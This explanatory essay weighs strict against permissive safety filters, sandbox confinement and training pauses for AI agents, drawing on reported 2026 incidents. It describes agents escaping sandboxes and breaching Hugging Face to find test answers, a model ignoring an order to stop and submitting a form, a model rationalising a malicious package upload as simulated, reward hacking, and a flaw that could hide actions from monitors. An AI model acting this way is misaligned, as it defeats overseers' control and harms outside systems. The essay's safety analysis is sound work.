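In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the sandboxes, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for answers to the test. Similar behaviour had appeared in training runs in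 May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

During training, if a filter misses an action it should have blocked, the algorithm may also reinforce that action. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it in the July tests.

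Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. Researchers trained a large model on 80 real environments in which agents had cheated or could cheat, then ran it through simulated security tests in which another model faked the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a filter occasionally missing a bad action, because all 80 environments were open to cheating. Still, it suggests that $H$ should include what the agent learns from a successful misdeed, just as $C$ should include lost practice.

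Under the strict policy described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is reasonable if a mistaken pause wastes some hours of computing and a missed problem could lead to another break-in. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes too readily dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

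A strict filter can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If it blocks the only legitimate way to finish a task, the agent can earn the reward only by cheating or getting around the filter. Anthropic has found that environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It advises outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution before running it.

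The July incident fits this pattern. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they used to coordinate. They were very hard, and some may have had no known solution, but no filter had made them impossible. Applying the finding to filters is therefore an inference, though an agent in a sandbox may not be able to tell why it keeps failing.

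The inference matters more for newer models. In an account of another model's internal testing, OpenAI writes that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox limit, while the newer model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic now tests for this behavior before release with a misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution.

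Training against a filter can also teach an agent to evade it. For its tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the training version so that models would have no incentive to evade the monitoring, but doesn't describe the change. One option would be to leave flagged rollouts out of the update. The agent would then not be penalized for wrongly flagged actions, though it still wouldn't learn from them.

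The July incident also doesn't show that OpenAI needed to ban ordinary commands, because OpenAI hadn't applied its production safeguards to those tests. It later found that its ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Both results concern unsafe actions getting through, and OpenAI's summary doesn't include how often the same safeguards would block safe work.

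### Permissive filters and the first real deletion

On the permissive view, a filter should block only the actions it must. A theorem by Oh and colleagues supports this in principle, because a filter with no false positives leaves the best safe policy available.

The practical argument for a looser filter is that it lets the agent make its early mistakes in training, where deleting the wrong folder spoils one rollout. If a ban postpones the agent's first deletions until after release, the same mistake can destroy a user's files.

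The evidence for that last step is weak. Song and colleagues measured solved tasks, not destructive mistakes. The shielded Snake agents' losses are better evidence that the agents did not know about hazards than that they lacked practice with safe actions.

Known mistakes don't clearly come from a lack of practice either. The agent in Anthropic's log that deleted remote branches had misread an instruction. In October 2026, The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. The model evidently knew how to submit a form but still needed to learn when not to.

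If the reward depends only on the tests, an agent won't learn from practice to delete carefully, because careful and careless deletions that pass the tests earn the same reward. Combining that reward with a permissive filter could produce an agent that deletes often and badly. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how an agent completed a task, and that reward it for stopping safely when a task is broken. Developers who relax a filter probably need similar graders.

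Developers could also use supervised training on good examples to teach an agent when and how to delete. The agent would learn this without trying dangerous commands itself, but it wouldn't see the results of its own mistakes.

Advocates of strict and permissive filters have less to disagree about when a narrower rule stops the same harms. For example, ending a repository's Git history just before the published fix prevents an agent from copying the fix but still lets it use Git. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the filter can't distinguish safe uses of an action from harmful ones.

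### Confinement in place of refusal

For those cases, developers can allow the command and contain its effects. This lowers $H$ instead of improving the estimate of $p$. If `rm -rf ~` can destroy only a disposable copy of a home directory, $H$ might fall from 1,000 to 10. The threshold for blocking then rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, with no change to the classifier.

Different actions need different kinds of containment.

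| Risky action | How developers can contain it | What the agent can practise |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | A disposable container for each rollout | Deciding which folders it can delete |
| Discarding edits or rewriting history | A snapshot from just before the step | Checking the result and recovering from a mistake |
| Installing packages | A local mirror with approved versions | Choosing compatible versions and fixing failed installations |
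| Pushing changes or deleting remote branches | A mock remote repository inside the sandbox | Merging work and cleaning up old branches |

Confining an agent to a mock repository can also make its practice more instructive. Developers could add an imaginary colleague's unfinished branch and lower the reward if the agent deletes it. The agent would then encounter a simulated version of the harm, which it never does if a filter blocks every attempt.

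Disposable containers are already practical at scale. Each training step in NVIDIA's recipe runs 32 attempts at each of 16 tasks, which requires 512 separate containers. Each attempt can last up to an hour and 200 turns. A separate program monitors memory use and kills runaway processes.

OpenAI has built what *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, calls an "offline world". Agents get browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but they see indexed and cached web pages instead of live sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

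A strict filter takes a lot of work to build and maintain. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune he thought the more extreme step of physically separating data centres from the internet would involve huge overhead. He doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone. An OpenAI security engineer also said that training runs need access to many resources and that thousands of researchers constantly create and change environments.

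OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers. This overhead comes from the whole safety system, not just the sandbox, but developers who expect sandboxes to fail will also need some monitoring.

### When the sandbox fails or misleads

The July incident exposed a weakness in one of these containment methods. OpenAI had given its agents an internal package service so that they could install software without open internet access. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the service. The service was meant to reduce false positives. A complete ban on installing packages would have closed this route but made some tasks impossible.

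In a simpler failure on 20 September, a model used a configuration error to get outside the offline world, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own sandboxes, which used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped virtual machines, and some communicated between machines that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found but considers complete isolation not feasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

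A sandbox that might leak should have a stricter filter than one that can't. Suppose a harmful action does 10 units of harm if its effects stay inside the sandbox and 1,000 if they escape. If they escape 1% of the time, $H$ averages 19.9 and the threshold is 4.8%. If they escape 10% of the time, $H$ averages 109 and the threshold falls to 0.9%.

Even a very reliable sandbox can fail when there are many attempts. If each of the 512 rollouts in a training step had an independent 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be 40%. Escapes may not be independent, however, because the agents in July shared what they had learned.

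Confinement and filtering work better together than either does alone. The filter can be strict about attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and permissive about deletions, installations and Git commands inside it. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts roughly follows this division, but it could still produce false positives, because checking network settings is also a normal way to diagnose a failed download.

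A sandbox can also be too unrealistic. A cached shop can show a product page, but developers have to simulate what happens when the agent places an order. A mock repository has no colleague who objects to a bad merge. UNN notes that no one yet knows how training on cached pages compares with training on the live web.

Agents might also learn that nothing they do in such environments matters. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious package would be a real attack if its environment were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, according to the company's account in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic calls the model's conclusion motivated reasoning, but also blames the setup, because the instructions said there was no internet access.

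This incident shows that an agent can become less cautious when its environment looks harmless. It happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show that practice in sandboxes caused the model's belief. Anthropic now recommends that testers tell a model not to access the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

### Pauses as complete restriction

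A pause in training is the extreme case of a strict filter, because it blocks every action, harmful or safe, while it lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | What resumed | What the company wrote about the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for pre-release models, for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning by 31 August | No stated loss of capability |
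| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Some work under new controls by 18 August | "great cost and delays to frontier research" |
| OpenAI, September | Tool-using training and internal use of its most capable models | Training and internal use on 1 October, without live internet | Live internet not necessary for training |

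OpenAI's summer restrictions went further than the two-week pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. In mid-August, many workloads for Astra, its next model, still could not run until security was stronger. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its account of the incident.

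The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to test its sandboxes, fix the flaws and improve its monitoring and shutdown systems.

OpenAI said its summer pause was expensive and caused delay, but didn't mention a loss of capability in the model. Anthropic's August post doesn't mention one either. A loss could still have occurred, but measuring it would require a comparison with a model trained without interruption.

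A short, complete pause in training may do less lasting harm to an agent's skills than a mild filter that always wrongly blocks the same action. When training resumes with the same tasks, the agent can practise everything it would have practised without the pause. A permanent ban on deletion stops the agent from practising that skill in any rollout, so additional training can't make up for it. The pause does delay training, which matters a great deal to a company in competition with others.

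Selective pauses are harder to judge. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's high-risk environments were waiting for manual review, and others needed a new version of the classifier. It is right to keep an environment out of training if it rewards cheating, but a long suspension of a sound environment that merely involves risky tools could deprive the agent of its only practice with them.

Developers can repair environments instead of discarding them, as Anthropic had earlier shown. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and required each environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

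Both companies kept tight network restrictions in October. Anthropic cut live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune reports that the company dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and began removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but this result covers only known misses and does not include a false-positive rate.

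There was still reason for caution about OpenAI's safeguards. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported flaws found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of the flaws to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

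OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify broader access, but according to Engadget it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. The restriction could therefore last much longer than either pause. If the restriction makes agents less capable, the effect would probably appear first in tasks that depend on live websites, such as handling a page that has changed since the agent last loaded it.
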